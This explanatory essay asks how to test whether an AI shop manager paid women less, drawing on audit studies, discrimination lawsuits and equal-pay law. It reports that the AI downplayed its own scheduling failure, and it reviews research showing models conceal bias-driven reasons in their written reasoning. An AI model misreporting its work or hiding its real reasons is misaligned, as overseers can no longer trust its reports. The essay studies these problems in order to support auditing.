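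Language models often break the second condition because they can answer the same request differently each time. For example, a model might ignore names and offer $24 half the time and $22 the other half. In a single matched pair, it would offer the man more a quarter of the time, the woman more a quarter of the time, and both the same amount half the time. A single $2 gap is therefore weak evidence that gender affected the offer, and the tester has to repeat the comparison. Luna's hiring met neither condition, since the applicants had different histories and Luna's standards seem to have varied.

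### What a few applications reveal about one employer

Human recruiters are also inconsistent, and regulators who test them can send only a limited number of applications before someone notices. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) worked out how much a regulator can learn about one employer within those limits. They reanalyzed experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned names that signaled race or sex to fictitious résumés, sent the résumés to real job openings, and recorded which applicants the employer called back.

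Their main example was Nunley and colleagues' study of racial discrimination, in which the researchers sent four applications to each of 2,305 US job openings for recent college graduates. Employers called back 18.0% of applicants with distinctively white names and 15.4% of those with distinctively Black names. Such a gap could arise because every employer discriminates a little or because a few discriminate a lot. Kline and Walters compared the callbacks within each job and found that most employers barely discriminate and a few do so heavily. They estimate that about 17% discriminate against Black applicants.

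That estimate can replace the invented 30% in the shop example as the prior probability that any one employer discriminates. If either none or all of the employers discriminated, we would already know the answer for each one, and its callbacks could not change it.

An employer that ignores names and calls back two of four applicants, two of them white and two Black, will pick both white applicants one time in six. This is the rule for two men and two women again. Kline and Walters found that at least 85% of the employers that called both white applicants and neither Black one were discriminating. A simpler model, which divides employers into those that do not discriminate and those that all do so to the same degree, gives 62%. Going from 17% to 62% takes a Bayes factor of about 8, compared with 1.8 for the wages at the shop. (It can exceed 6 because discrimination also affects how many people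 an employer calls.)

The applicants' qualifications also matter. When the two white applicants had weaker résumés than the two Black ones, the 62% rose to 79%. The equivalent at Andon Market would be finding that Johnson had less experience than the women.

For gender, Kline and Walters used a study in Mexico City that sent eight applications, four from men and four from women, to each of 802 openings. Employers called back 13.8% of the women and 10.8% of the men. Even so, at least 9% of the employers discriminated against women, and at least 19% against men. Among those that called back one man and no women, at least 85% were discriminating against women. The researchers could infer this from a single callback only because they had 801 other employers to compare with.

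#### False accusations and missed cases

A regulator has to decide how probable discrimination must be before it investigates an employer. Lowering the threshold catches more guilty employers but also leads to more accusations against innocent ones. Kline and Walters used their simpler model to see what would happen if the regulator investigated only when the probability of discrimination was above 80%.

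| Applications sent to each employer | Innocent employers investigated | Discriminating employers investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 4, half with Black names | almost none | almost none |
| 10, half with Black names | under 0.2% | about 7.5% |
| 10, with stronger résumés for the Black applicants | under 0.2% | about 10% |

With four applications, the regulator could catch more guilty employers by lowering the threshold for investigation until 1% of innocent employers were investigated. The threshold would then be a 33% probability of discrimination. Most of the investigations would be mistakes, because innocent employers are so much more numerous that 1% of them outnumber the guilty employers the test picks out.

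With ten applications, accusations are fairly reliable, but passing the test is only weak evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate. Out of 1,000 employers, about 170 discriminate. The regulator investigates roughly 13 of them, along with one or two innocent employers, and misses the other 157. About 16% of the employers it leaves alone discriminate, compared with 17% of all employers.

The regulator in this exercise knows how discrimination varies across employers. Kline and Walters also considered a more cautious regulator, who knows only what the original experiment could establish and wants to limit the worst possible outcome. That regulator would raise the threshold from 80% to 83% and open slightly fewer investigations.

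Larger experiments on individual companies have since become possible. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), Kline, Rose and Walters graded 97 companies from their large experiment, which had sent up to 1,000 applications to each firm. The grades indicate a strong preference for male names at four companies and for female names at four others. Most of the rest showed a negligible gap. But the paper describes the estimates for single firms as noisy and warns against treating the grades as legal findings.

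These percentages don't apply directly to Luna, because they describe callbacks from human recruiters. Nobody has tested a large sample of AI managers to learn how many are biased, so the prior for a shop like Andon Market is still a guess.

### What a single case can establish

One case can refute a claim that something never happens. If Andon Labs had said that Luna would never pay a woman less than a man, the Times' figures would have disproved it. But they do not disprove the claim that Luna never pays a woman less because of her sex.

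A single case can also show how a pay gap arises. If the saved records showed that Luna asked all three applicants what they hoped to earn and offered each exactly that, this one shop would be enough to establish that an AI manager can turn a gap in requested pay into a gap in actual pay. Other employers could then check their own systems for the same behavior, but they would still have to find out how often it happens and how much it costs women.

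An investigation doesn't require proof of bias. In Kline and Walters' analysis, the regulator investigates whenever the expected benefit is greater than the cost. Looking into Luna's offers would take Andon Labs little work, since it would involve three job applications and whatever records the company kept, so even a 30% chance of bias seems reason enough. A public accusation needs much stronger evidence, and a criminal conviction needs stronger evidence still. Kass and Raftery cite an argument by the statistician Ian Evett that forensic evidence should be conclusive on its own only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. Reaching those odds from a 30% probability would take a Bayes factor of more than 2,300.

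Finally, a single case can show that an employer wronged a particular person. If the records showed that Luna cut an offer to $22 after learning that the applicant was a woman, the applicant would have suffered disparate treatment, however Luna treated other women. Tests showing that Luna tended to offer women less would not prove that it did so in her case. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls this a lasting difficulty for the law, because the evidence of discrimination is often statistical, while a legal claim has to identify a concrete decision that discrimination affected.

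An investigator can sometimes examine an AI's past decision directly through a *replay*, which means running the decision again from its saved inputs, either unchanged or with one detail altered, such as the applicant's name. Replaying Luna's offers would require the saved records and the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

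## Single complaints that led to investigations

Andon Labs has not released the records behind Luna's wages. In other cases, one person's complaint led regulators, lawyers or outside investigators to examine how a decision was made. Four such cases began with a credit limit, a rejected application, a tax form and a long run of rejections. Only the tax form case, *Jong v. Apple*, concerned wages, and people set those wages. The other three concerned software that made or influenced decisions.

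### Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card credit card in August 2019. Goldman used a statistical model to decide who could have one and how much they could borrow. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where married couples own most property together. A customer service agent could not tell him why. One of Apple's founders replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife.

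For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained bank data that neither couple could see, covering nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It analyzed the data using regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar results, and the Department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

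Officials also asked Goldman to explain its decision about each person who had complained. In every case, the bank cited factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the bank assessed each spouse's own credit record. Those records could differ if, for example, one spouse had signed the mortgage and held several credit cards while the other had a single card.

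The entrepreneur and his wife shared their money but not necessarily their credit histories, so comparing their limits was a much weaker test for bias than it seemed. Millions of Americans applied in the first few months, so some couples were likely to receive very different limits even from an unbiased bank.

Goldman reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands' within days. The increases alone don't show that the first decision was unfair, because a bank facing bad publicity has a reason to raise limits either way.

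The Department's conclusion also does not establish that women did as well as men. Suppose a bank gives a $2,000 credit limit to anyone with a short credit history and $10,000 to anyone with a long one. If 60% of women and 40% of men have short histories, women's limits average $5,200 and men's $6,800. A comparison of people with equivalent histories would miss this $1,600 difference, even if women had shorter histories because couples tended to put the mortgage in the husband's name.

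The Department acknowledged this problem, writing that lenders may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history but that these often reflect past discrimination. It called for stronger laws on credit scoring and lending. It did not publish the average credit limits for women and men or list the factors in its regression, so outsiders cannot tell how large a gap adjusting for them may have removed.

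The complaint did uncover a different fault. Goldman made customers wait six months before they could ask for a higher credit limit, and the law required the bank to explain why it refused credit, but not why it set a low limit. Goldman dropped the waiting period after the complaints.

### iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired people to teach English online to students in China. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and got an automatic rejection. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the second application as "otherwise identical".

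This was a matched test with age in place of gender, so neither the applicant's experience nor a fixed rule that ignored age could explain the result. The remaining innocent explanation is luck. Suppose the company ignored birth dates and interviewed a random share *p* of similar applications. The chance of a rejection followed by an interview would be:

(1 − p) × p

This probability is 9% if the company interviewed one applicant in ten, and it peaks at 25% if the company interviewed one in two. If the applicant was otherwise acceptable, a strict age limit would produce the pattern every time, so a single pair favors the age limit by at least four to one. Three pairs with the same result would favor it by at least 64 to one. Something else might have changed between the two applications, such as the number of vacancies, but she could have checked that by applying again with her real birth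 date.

Two applications could not have shown her the exact rule or how many other people it affected. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued in May 2022 after talks with the company failed. It alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, as Claims Journal (2023) reported. The company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each.

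iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing, and the case ended without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) accordingly refers to "alleged" practices. The age limits are thus the EEOC's account of the software rather than a court's finding, although the applicant's experience fits that account closely.

The two age limits would also have treated women and men differently, but only between the ages of 55 and 59. The software would have rejected a woman of 57 and accepted a man of 57 with the same résumé. A tester who changed only the gender cue would have found no difference at age 30, because both applicants would have passed, or at 65, because both would have failed. A matched test can therefore miss unequal treatment if all its fictitious applicants are the same age.

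The settlement barred iTutorGroup from discriminating by age or sex and from asking applicants for their birth dates, according to the EEOC (2025). The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so these terms would matter only if it started again.

### Jong v. Apple

Justina Jong has worked for Apple in California since 2013. In 2019 she saw a male colleague's tax form on an office printer and learned that he earned $10,000 more than she did for an equivalent role, as Law & Crime reported.

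The form gave her a specific person to compare her pay with and a figure, which most employees never get. But an American wage statement shows a year's taxable pay, which can include bonuses and company stock as well as salary. It does not show the person's experience or performance ratings. By itself, the form was the same kind of evidence as the wages at Andon Market.

Jong and another employee, Amina Salgado, sued Apple in June 2024 on behalf of more than 12,000 women in its engineering, marketing and customer support divisions in California. Jong and Salgado's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) focuses on company-wide practices that could have lowered many women's pay, and does not mention the printer.

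According to the plaintiffs, Apple asked applicants about their previous pay until the fall of 2017 and used the answers to set starting salaries. It offered Jong roughly the base salary she had earned in her last job. California then banned the question, and from January 2018 at the latest Apple asked applicants what they expected to earn instead. The plaintiffs argue that this changed little because people usually name a figure slightly above their current pay. They add that percentage raises widened the gap in dollars, and that Apple's performance reviews rewarded men and penalized women for the same behavior.

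The alleged mechanism resembles the one on Hired.com, where women asked for less than similar men and firms' offers followed the requests. But people set the pay at Apple. The plaintiffs allege that company officers approved every pay decision, and they do not blame software. The case shows how an employer could create a gap by asking questions that an AI manager might also ask, but it is not evidence about how AI managers behave.

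Salgado's experience is better evidence of underpayment than the tax form. She complained several times that she earned less than men who did similar work. Apple investigated internally and left her pay unchanged. After another complaint, it hired an outside firm, which concluded that she was right, according to the lawsuit. Apple raised her pay in late 2023 but refused to compensate her for earlier years. The firm's conclusion is stronger evidence than the raise, because an employer may raise someone's pay just to end a dispute. But it covers only one employee, and the firm's report is not public.

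In January 2025, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court refused to dismiss most of the case against Apple. He ruled that the workers had adequately alleged violations "at this stage" (Konnath, 2025, *Apple Can't Yet Ditch Bulk Of Proposed Pay Bias Class Action*). Apple had argued that the workers had not identified a company practice that caused unequal pay. ArcaMax reported that Schulman saw a "reasonable possibility" that the equal-pay claims could proceed as a class action but wanted evidence before deciding. Apple did defeat a claim for back pay for former employees, according to AppleInsider.

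In June 2026, the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, still listed Schulman's order as the only important ruling in the case. The order did not decide whether Apple underpaid women as a group or whether Jong's colleague earned more because he was a man.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and received only rejections. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

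Some details suggested automation. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard also rejected him for a position whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Derek Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday continue. She contrasted his case with an earlier one in which the plaintiff relied only on his own dismissal and the court declined to infer a disparity from "a single data point". Lin considered 100 rejections from many employers comparable to one employer rejecting 100 similar applicants.

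The comparison may be good enough for deciding whether a lawsuit can continue, but it is weaker statistical evidence. Mobley's applications all went through Workday's platform, but they also all relied on his résumé, so a weak résumé could explain every rejection. It could not if the applications had come from a hundred different people.

Chance is also a more plausible explanation than it first appears, because so many applications go through Workday's software. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through it since September 2020. If each application had a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 straight failures would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a million people had each sent 100 applications with those odds, about 5,900 of them would have failed every time. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that a computer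 was involved, but it does not show why the application was rejected.

#### What the courts have decided

Lin's order also dealt with who is responsible when software rejects people. Workday argued that it was only a vendor. Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its product to sort applicants by age, because the spreadsheet would have no part in the decision.

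The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to disadvantage anyone. Knowing about a harmful effect is not enough for such a claim.

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must actively join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The legal standard at that stage was close to plausibility, and the order's only direct consequence was that potential members would be notified of the case.

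News reports sometimes treat rulings like these as verdicts on the software. The table lists the main rulings. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports the one from January 2024, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports those from 2026.

| Date | What the court did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first version of the lawsuit | Mobley could revise it and try again |
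| July 2024 | Allowed disparate impact claims and dismissed claims of intent | Both sides could gather evidence |
| May 2025 | Preliminarily certified the age collective | Other applicants could join |
| June 2026 | Ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data | The plaintiffs could not obtain it |
| June 2026 | Kept the claims under California law | The case stayed broader than federal law |
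| July 2026 | Refused Workday an immediate appeal on age claims by applicants | The case continued in the same court |

None of these rulings is a finding that Workday's software is biased, or that it is fair.

By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs were also seeking nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It argued there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people who joined. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation and had not analyzed age, because the plaintiffs' data did not include it. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

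Workday's filings compare 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. If the features had caused many of the rejections, applicants should have done worse at the 112. But most applications fail at any employer, so individual accounts are a poor way to detect the difference. To make the comparison useful, an analyst would need the share of older and younger applicants who passed screening in each group. More than three years into the lawsuit, neither side has published those figures.

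### What made an observation informative

The iTutorGroup applicant had the strongest evidence because she applied twice and changed only one detail. The Apple Card entrepreneur and Jong each compared two people who could have differed in many ways. Mobley had 100 results but no younger or white applicant with the same résumé to compare them with.

He could have run a test more like the one at iTutorGroup by sending some employers a second version of his application without his graduation year, 1995, which suggested his age. An applicant to Andon Market could have sent Luna the same work history under a man's name and a woman's. One such pair would have been weaker evidence than the pair at iTutorGroup, because a language model's output can vary even when the input is the same.

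Investigators were most useful when they could see how the decision-maker had treated many people. New York's officials had the credit records that the couples on Twitter lacked, and the EEOC identified an alleged rule and more than 200 people it affected. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs have a large group of applicants but, by Workday's account, no data on their ages, and adding more people to the lawsuit will not supply them.

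This section includes these four cases because they became known, so they cannot show how often such complaints are justified. The entrepreneur had an audience on Twitter, the iTutorGroup applicant thought of changing her birth date, and Jong happened to pass a printer. Many people who receive an unfair offer never see anyone else's, and many complaints that investigators reject never reach the news. Estimating that rate would require a complete list of complaints from one agency or employer, including those it dismissed.

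## Checking the reason given for a pay difference

In April 2026, Luna answered ten questions from The New York Times by email. It did not explain why its staff had no benefits, according to the text in The Star, but it said that Felix Johnson earned $2 an hour more than the two women because he had more experience. This is a claim about three people's work histories and about how Luna set their wages, and Andon Labs could check both.

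### The records to ask for

Andon Labs probably has many of the necessary records. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the AI agents running its vending machines produce Slack messages, exchanges with other agents, written reasoning and tool commands. Staff can't read all of this, so the company uses other language models to monitor it. Nobody outside the company knows whether it saved the same kinds of records from Luna's hiring.

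| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Whether Luna advertised one job or two, and at what pay |
| Résumés and applications | How much experience each person reported |
| Interview transcripts | What Luna learned about each person, and whether it asked everyone the same questions |
| Pay requests | Whether the wages simply match what each person asked for |
| Luna's instructions and memory | Whether it had a pay scale or a wage budget, and what it noted about each applicant |
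| All offers in order, including those that candidates declined | What Luna knew at each point, and what it offered other experienced people |
| Messages and edits from Andon Labs staff | Whether a person chose or changed a wage |

The search should extend beyond Luna's own files. According to Fortune, each Andon Labs business has a lead agent and several sub-agents that handle tasks such as customer communications. Luna's post on Andon Market mentions a phone system that works "through Wren", so the agent that interviewed the applicants may not be the one that set their pay. In the same post, Luna responded to someone who had asked for logs separating human decisions from its own. It gave examples of orders and schedule changes it had approved alone, but it provided no logs, and none of the examples was about wages.

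### Four questions to ask in order

#### Was it true?

"Experience" could mean years in any shop, years in a similar shop or years in charge of other staff. An investigator should pick one meaning before looking at the résumés, because someone who has already seen them may pick the one that puts Johnson first. He was 30, so he had at most about 12 years of adult work experience. A woman of 45 who had always worked in shops would have more than twice that.

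If the claim is false, the case against Luna becomes much stronger. Using the earlier illustrative figures, learning that both women had more experience than Johnson would raise the estimated probability of bias from 30% to 84%.

If the claim is true, it removes most of the evidence for bias but doesn't show fairness. Suppose an unbiased manager pays the most experienced employee the most in 90% of shops, and a manager biased against women does so in 95% of shops where that employee is a man. Finding that the most experienced employee is a man and is paid the most then gives a Bayes factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a 30% belief in bias to 31%.

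#### Did Luna know it when it set the pay?

Johnson's experience cannot have affected his wage if Luna learned about it after setting the wage. The résumé and interview transcript would show what information Luna had, and the dates of the offers would show whether Luna had it before making them.

The order also affects what Luna could have compared. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, describes Johnson as Luna's first employee. If Luna settled on $24 before interviewing the women, it could not have been comparing his experience with theirs. The comparison could only have been a reason to offer them less afterward. Luna might also have lowered its offers once it had someone to open the shop, since it told Sherwood News that the store's profitability is a measure of its success. That explanation doesn't involve gender, but Luna gave a different one.

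#### Did it apply the same rule to everyone?

Comparing the two women's wages is a simple way to check the reason given. Both women earned $22. If one had eight years of retail experience and the other had one year, Luna rewarded experience when it set Johnson's pay but not when it set the more experienced woman's pay.

The offers that candidates turned down would also help test Luna's explanation. An offer of $24 to a woman with a long retail career would support it, and the same offer to a man with almost no retail experience would undermine it. Luna's preference for applicants with retail experience would not be enough to show that experience explains the pay difference, because a factor can affect whom a manager hires without affecting what it pays them.

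Inconsistency would not prove bias either, because an erratic manager can overpay a man one week and a woman the next.

#### Does it account for the whole $2?

Suppose Luna's other offers show that it added 20 cents an hour for each year in retail. If Johnson had 12 years and one of the women had two, experience would explain the full $2. If she had seven, it would explain only $1, and something else would have to explain the remaining $1 an hour, or $2,000 a year.

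The 20-cent rate has to come from a source other than these three wages, such as a written pay scale or Luna's offers to other people. Otherwise an employer could seem to explain any gap by dividing it by the difference in years and calling the result its rate.

### The "store lead" title

Johnson's reported title of store lead could also explain his higher pay. If the extra $2 was for a lead's duties, Luna's answer to the Times was incomplete at best. But there is little evidence that he had a separate job, and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore describes Luna's hires as two shop assistants.

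The job advertisements and offer letters could show which of the two explanations is right. If Luna advertised a lead job at $24 and an assistant job at $22, the wage depended on the job. Experience may then have been Luna's reason for giving Johnson the lead job, and the four questions apply to that choice rather than to the wage. If Luna offered him $24 as an ordinary assistant and he became the lead after the shop opened, the title cannot explain his starting wage.

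An investigator should also ask what Johnson did that the women did not. Extra work such as keeping the keys, training new staff or handling complaints could explain the $2 difference, but a title with no added duties would not.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Unlike a human manager, who can try to remember making a decision, a language model has only the records that its software saves and shows it again. Unless Luna had kept a note about the wages, it would have answered the Times by looking at whatever information it could find and writing a reason that fitted. Its records were disorganized. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in, The Next Web reported. Luna also wrote messages that played down its failure to schedule anyone for three days, Backlund told Pena.

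Most managers would give "more experience" as the reason for a pay difference whether or not they were biased, so Luna's answer barely changes the odds of bias. For the same reason, Luna's failure to mention gender is not a sign that gender mattered. Whether the higher-paid person did have more experience is still worth checking.

#### Reasoning written before the decision

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If Andon Labs saved Luna's chain of thought from the day Luna set the wages, that record would be better evidence than an email sent later, but it could still leave out something important.

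Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats as the founding demonstration for modern language models. They added text to a prompt to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but the models did not mention the suggestion in their reasoning.

Newer models trained to reason at length do better, but not reliably. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its effect 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in a similar test, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues had found 39%. *Lie to Me*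 suggests that its rate was higher because its cues were easier to notice and it counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgment, and that the model itself may also have changed. Even at 74.8%, the model left out the cue in about a quarter of the answers that the cue had influenced.

#### Hidden reasons in hiring decisions

Models seem to be less open about race and gender in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that were identical except for signs of race or gender. Their prompts warned against discrimination, and some added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the settings where race or gender affected the decisions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers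 searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender.

They then looked at the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a built-in reasoning mode, changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention the signal for any of them. If it mentioned the signal for one such résumé in 20, the chance of finding no mention in 63 would be only about 4%.

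Some of the 63 flips may have been random, in which case the model's explanations for them omitted no bias. But random flips would go in both directions about equally, so they would not have produced an interview rate 10 to 11% higher for Black and female candidates.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used that idea as a test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven language models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and counted how often the decision flipped each way. If flips in one direction were clearly more common, the attribute had influenced the model. They counted the influence as hidden if the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. By this standard, gender had a hidden influence on hiring decisions in five of the seven models. The other two cited gender in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

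A model can give respectable reasons for opposite decisions. In an example from their loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it decided that good credit outweighed the same level of debt. It did not cite religion either time. A model judging job applicants could similarly call five years in retail "solid" for one and "limited" for another.

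Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps, than in résumé screening, where a plausible reason is easy to produce. Choosing between $22 and $24 seems closer to résumé screening. But neither hiring study asked a model to set pay or included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some researchers think such experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer, without mentioning a hint. A reason can also be genuine but incomplete. Luna may really have given Johnson credit for his experience, but more than it would have given a woman for the same experience.

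#### Human managers rationalize too

People also give sincere reasons that leave something out. In the recruiter experiment described earlier, someone who took hard bargaining as a sign of technical skill only in men could honestly say that a male candidate seemed more skilled. A human manager's explanation therefore needs the same checks as Luna's, but an investigator may also be able to replay the AI's decision with a different name.

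### How experience can carry gender

Even if Luna's explanation passes all four checks, gender could still have affected the wages. Women can have less experience to list because of career breaks for children or decisions by earlier employers.

A language model can introduce a gender difference when it has to fill in missing details. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan reported in Nature in 2025 that when ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men. When it evaluated résumés, it gave older men higher ratings. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men that would justify these results.

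The study was of ChatGPT, not Claude, and the model invented the résumés. Its findings matter most when an AI manager has little information about an applicant, as Luna may have had after a single short call. If a woman said only that she had "worked in shops for a while", Luna might have assumed three years where it would have assumed five for a man. Its notes would then show that he had more experience, and anyone who relied on them would conclude that Luna's explanation was true. An investigator should therefore count the years from dated job histories, not from Luna's summaries.

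### The equal-pay test

The California sales manager whose claim rested on one comparator relied on section 1197.5 of the state's Labor Code. The federal Equal Pay Act, which covers equal work, also requires the employer to justify a difference once the employee has proved it, as the Supreme Court held in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), a case that Plaintiff Magazine's *California Fair Pay Act* summarizes. There are four exceptions:

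- a seniority system
- a merit system
- a system that pays by the quantity or quality of work
- a factor other than sex, such as experience

California's law is broader. Until a 2015 reform, it covered only equal work in the same establishment, according to Advocate Magazine's *Ten years of California's Equal Pay Act*. It now covers "substantially similar" work, judged by skill, effort and responsibility together. The employee used for comparison can also work at another of the employer's locations, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024).

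California also limits when an employer can use experience to justify a pay difference. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the employer must show that experience is relevant to the job, consistent with business necessity, and not itself derived from a pay difference between the sexes. According to the employers' group CalChamber, the employer must also apply experience reasonably, and experience must account for the entire difference, alone or with other permitted factors. Seyfarth's *50 State Equal Pay Reference Guide* notes that even then, the defense fails if another business practice would have served the same purpose without the pay difference.

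#### Applying the test to the shop

If the women at Andon Market brought a claim under California law, whether Johnson was a comparator would depend more on his actual duties than on his title, because similar work does not require identical titles.

If the work was similar, Andon Labs would have to prove its reason for the pay difference. Retail experience is clearly relevant to a shop job, but the company would still need evidence that Johnson had more of it, that Luna used it consistently to set pay, and that it justified the full $2 difference. A pay scale written before the interviews would help a great deal, and much more than Luna's email, which gives a reason without the facts behind it. The women might argue that one rate for everyone would have staffed the shop just as well, and Andon Labs might reply that nobody with Johnson's experience would have taken the job for $22.

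If Johnson earned more only because he asked for more, the company would have to defend his pay request as a job-related factor, which is harder than defending experience as one.

#### Why a verdict would not settle whether Luna is biased

A court could decide this claim without deciding whether Luna treats women unfairly, because California does not require an employee to prove that the employer meant to discriminate or that a particular policy disadvantaged women. Seyfarth points out that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, does require proof of one or the other. A court hearing a Title VII claim would therefore come closer to examining how Luna makes its decisions.

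If Andon Labs had lost the applications and could not prove how much experience anyone had, it could lose the California case even if Luna had ignored gender, because the employer has to prove the exception. Now suppose that Johnson had ten more years in retail than either woman, and that Luna's written pay scale added 20 cents for each year. Andon Labs could then win, even if Luna would have offered $22 to a woman with the same experience as Johnson.

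## How to test a model with matched applicants

A tester can check directly whether Luna would have offered $22 to a woman with Johnson's experience by giving it such a woman's application. A matched test extends this to many applications, each in a man's version and a woman's version.

### The original tests on human employers

Some early researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are alike, and because the actors knew the purpose of the study, they could push the result toward what they expected. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) instead answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés adapted from real ones. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé might reach one employer as Emily Walsh's and another as Lakisha Washington's.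 Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised an applicant's chances of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience would have.

The researchers called their measure crude because they counted interview invitations and never saw a wage. A tester can ask a language model for a wage directly. The tester can also send it both versions of one application. A human recruiter would probably notice the duplication, but a model that gets each version in a separate conversation has no memory of the other.

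### The procedure

1. State a question that the test can answer. "Does Luna, as Andon Labs set it up in April 2026, offer men a higher hourly wage than women for the shop assistant job?" is narrow enough. "Is AI sexist?" is not.

2. Collect realistic applications, including weak ones. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used 120 real, anonymous résumés, five from each of 24 fields. Résumés written by a language model are riskier, because the model may build its own assumptions about men and women into them.

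3. Change only the gender cue. A name can also appear in an email address or a reference letter, and the tester has to change it there too. Comparing the two files line by line will catch accidental differences.

4. Copy the real instructions and tools. If the AI manager normally sees a wage budget and a list of current staff, the test should include them.

5. Fix the model version, and write down its exact name and settings. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

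6. Repeat each request, every time in a new conversation.

7. Record every response, including refusals. When a model refused a request, Gerszberg and colleagues sent it again until they got an answer. That gives a complete set of answers but can hide unequal treatment. If a model refuses ten of 100 women's applications and two of 100 men's, the difference disappears from the results.

8. Analyze the results by a plan written beforehand. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, as advisers to people negotiating a job offer. They explored the subject with 6,000 requests, then registered their predictions before running a second study with 80,000.

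### The estimate

The estimate is the average, over all applications, of the male-version offer minus the female-version offer:

estimate = sum of (male-version offer − female-version offer) ÷ number of applications

If the tester repeats each request, each offer in the formula is itself an average over the repeats. Three invented applications show the calculation:

| Application | Offer to Daniel | Offer to Emily | Difference |
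|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years in a bookshop | $24.00 | $23.00 | +$1.00 |
| Two years in a café | $22.00 | $22.00 | $0.00 |
| Four years in a pharmacy | $22.50 | $23.00 | −$0.50 |

The differences add up to 50 cents, so the estimate, which is their average, is about 17 cents an hour in men's favor. The estimate would be zero for a model that paid men $1 more for half the applications and women $1 more for the other half, so a tester should also report how much the differences vary.

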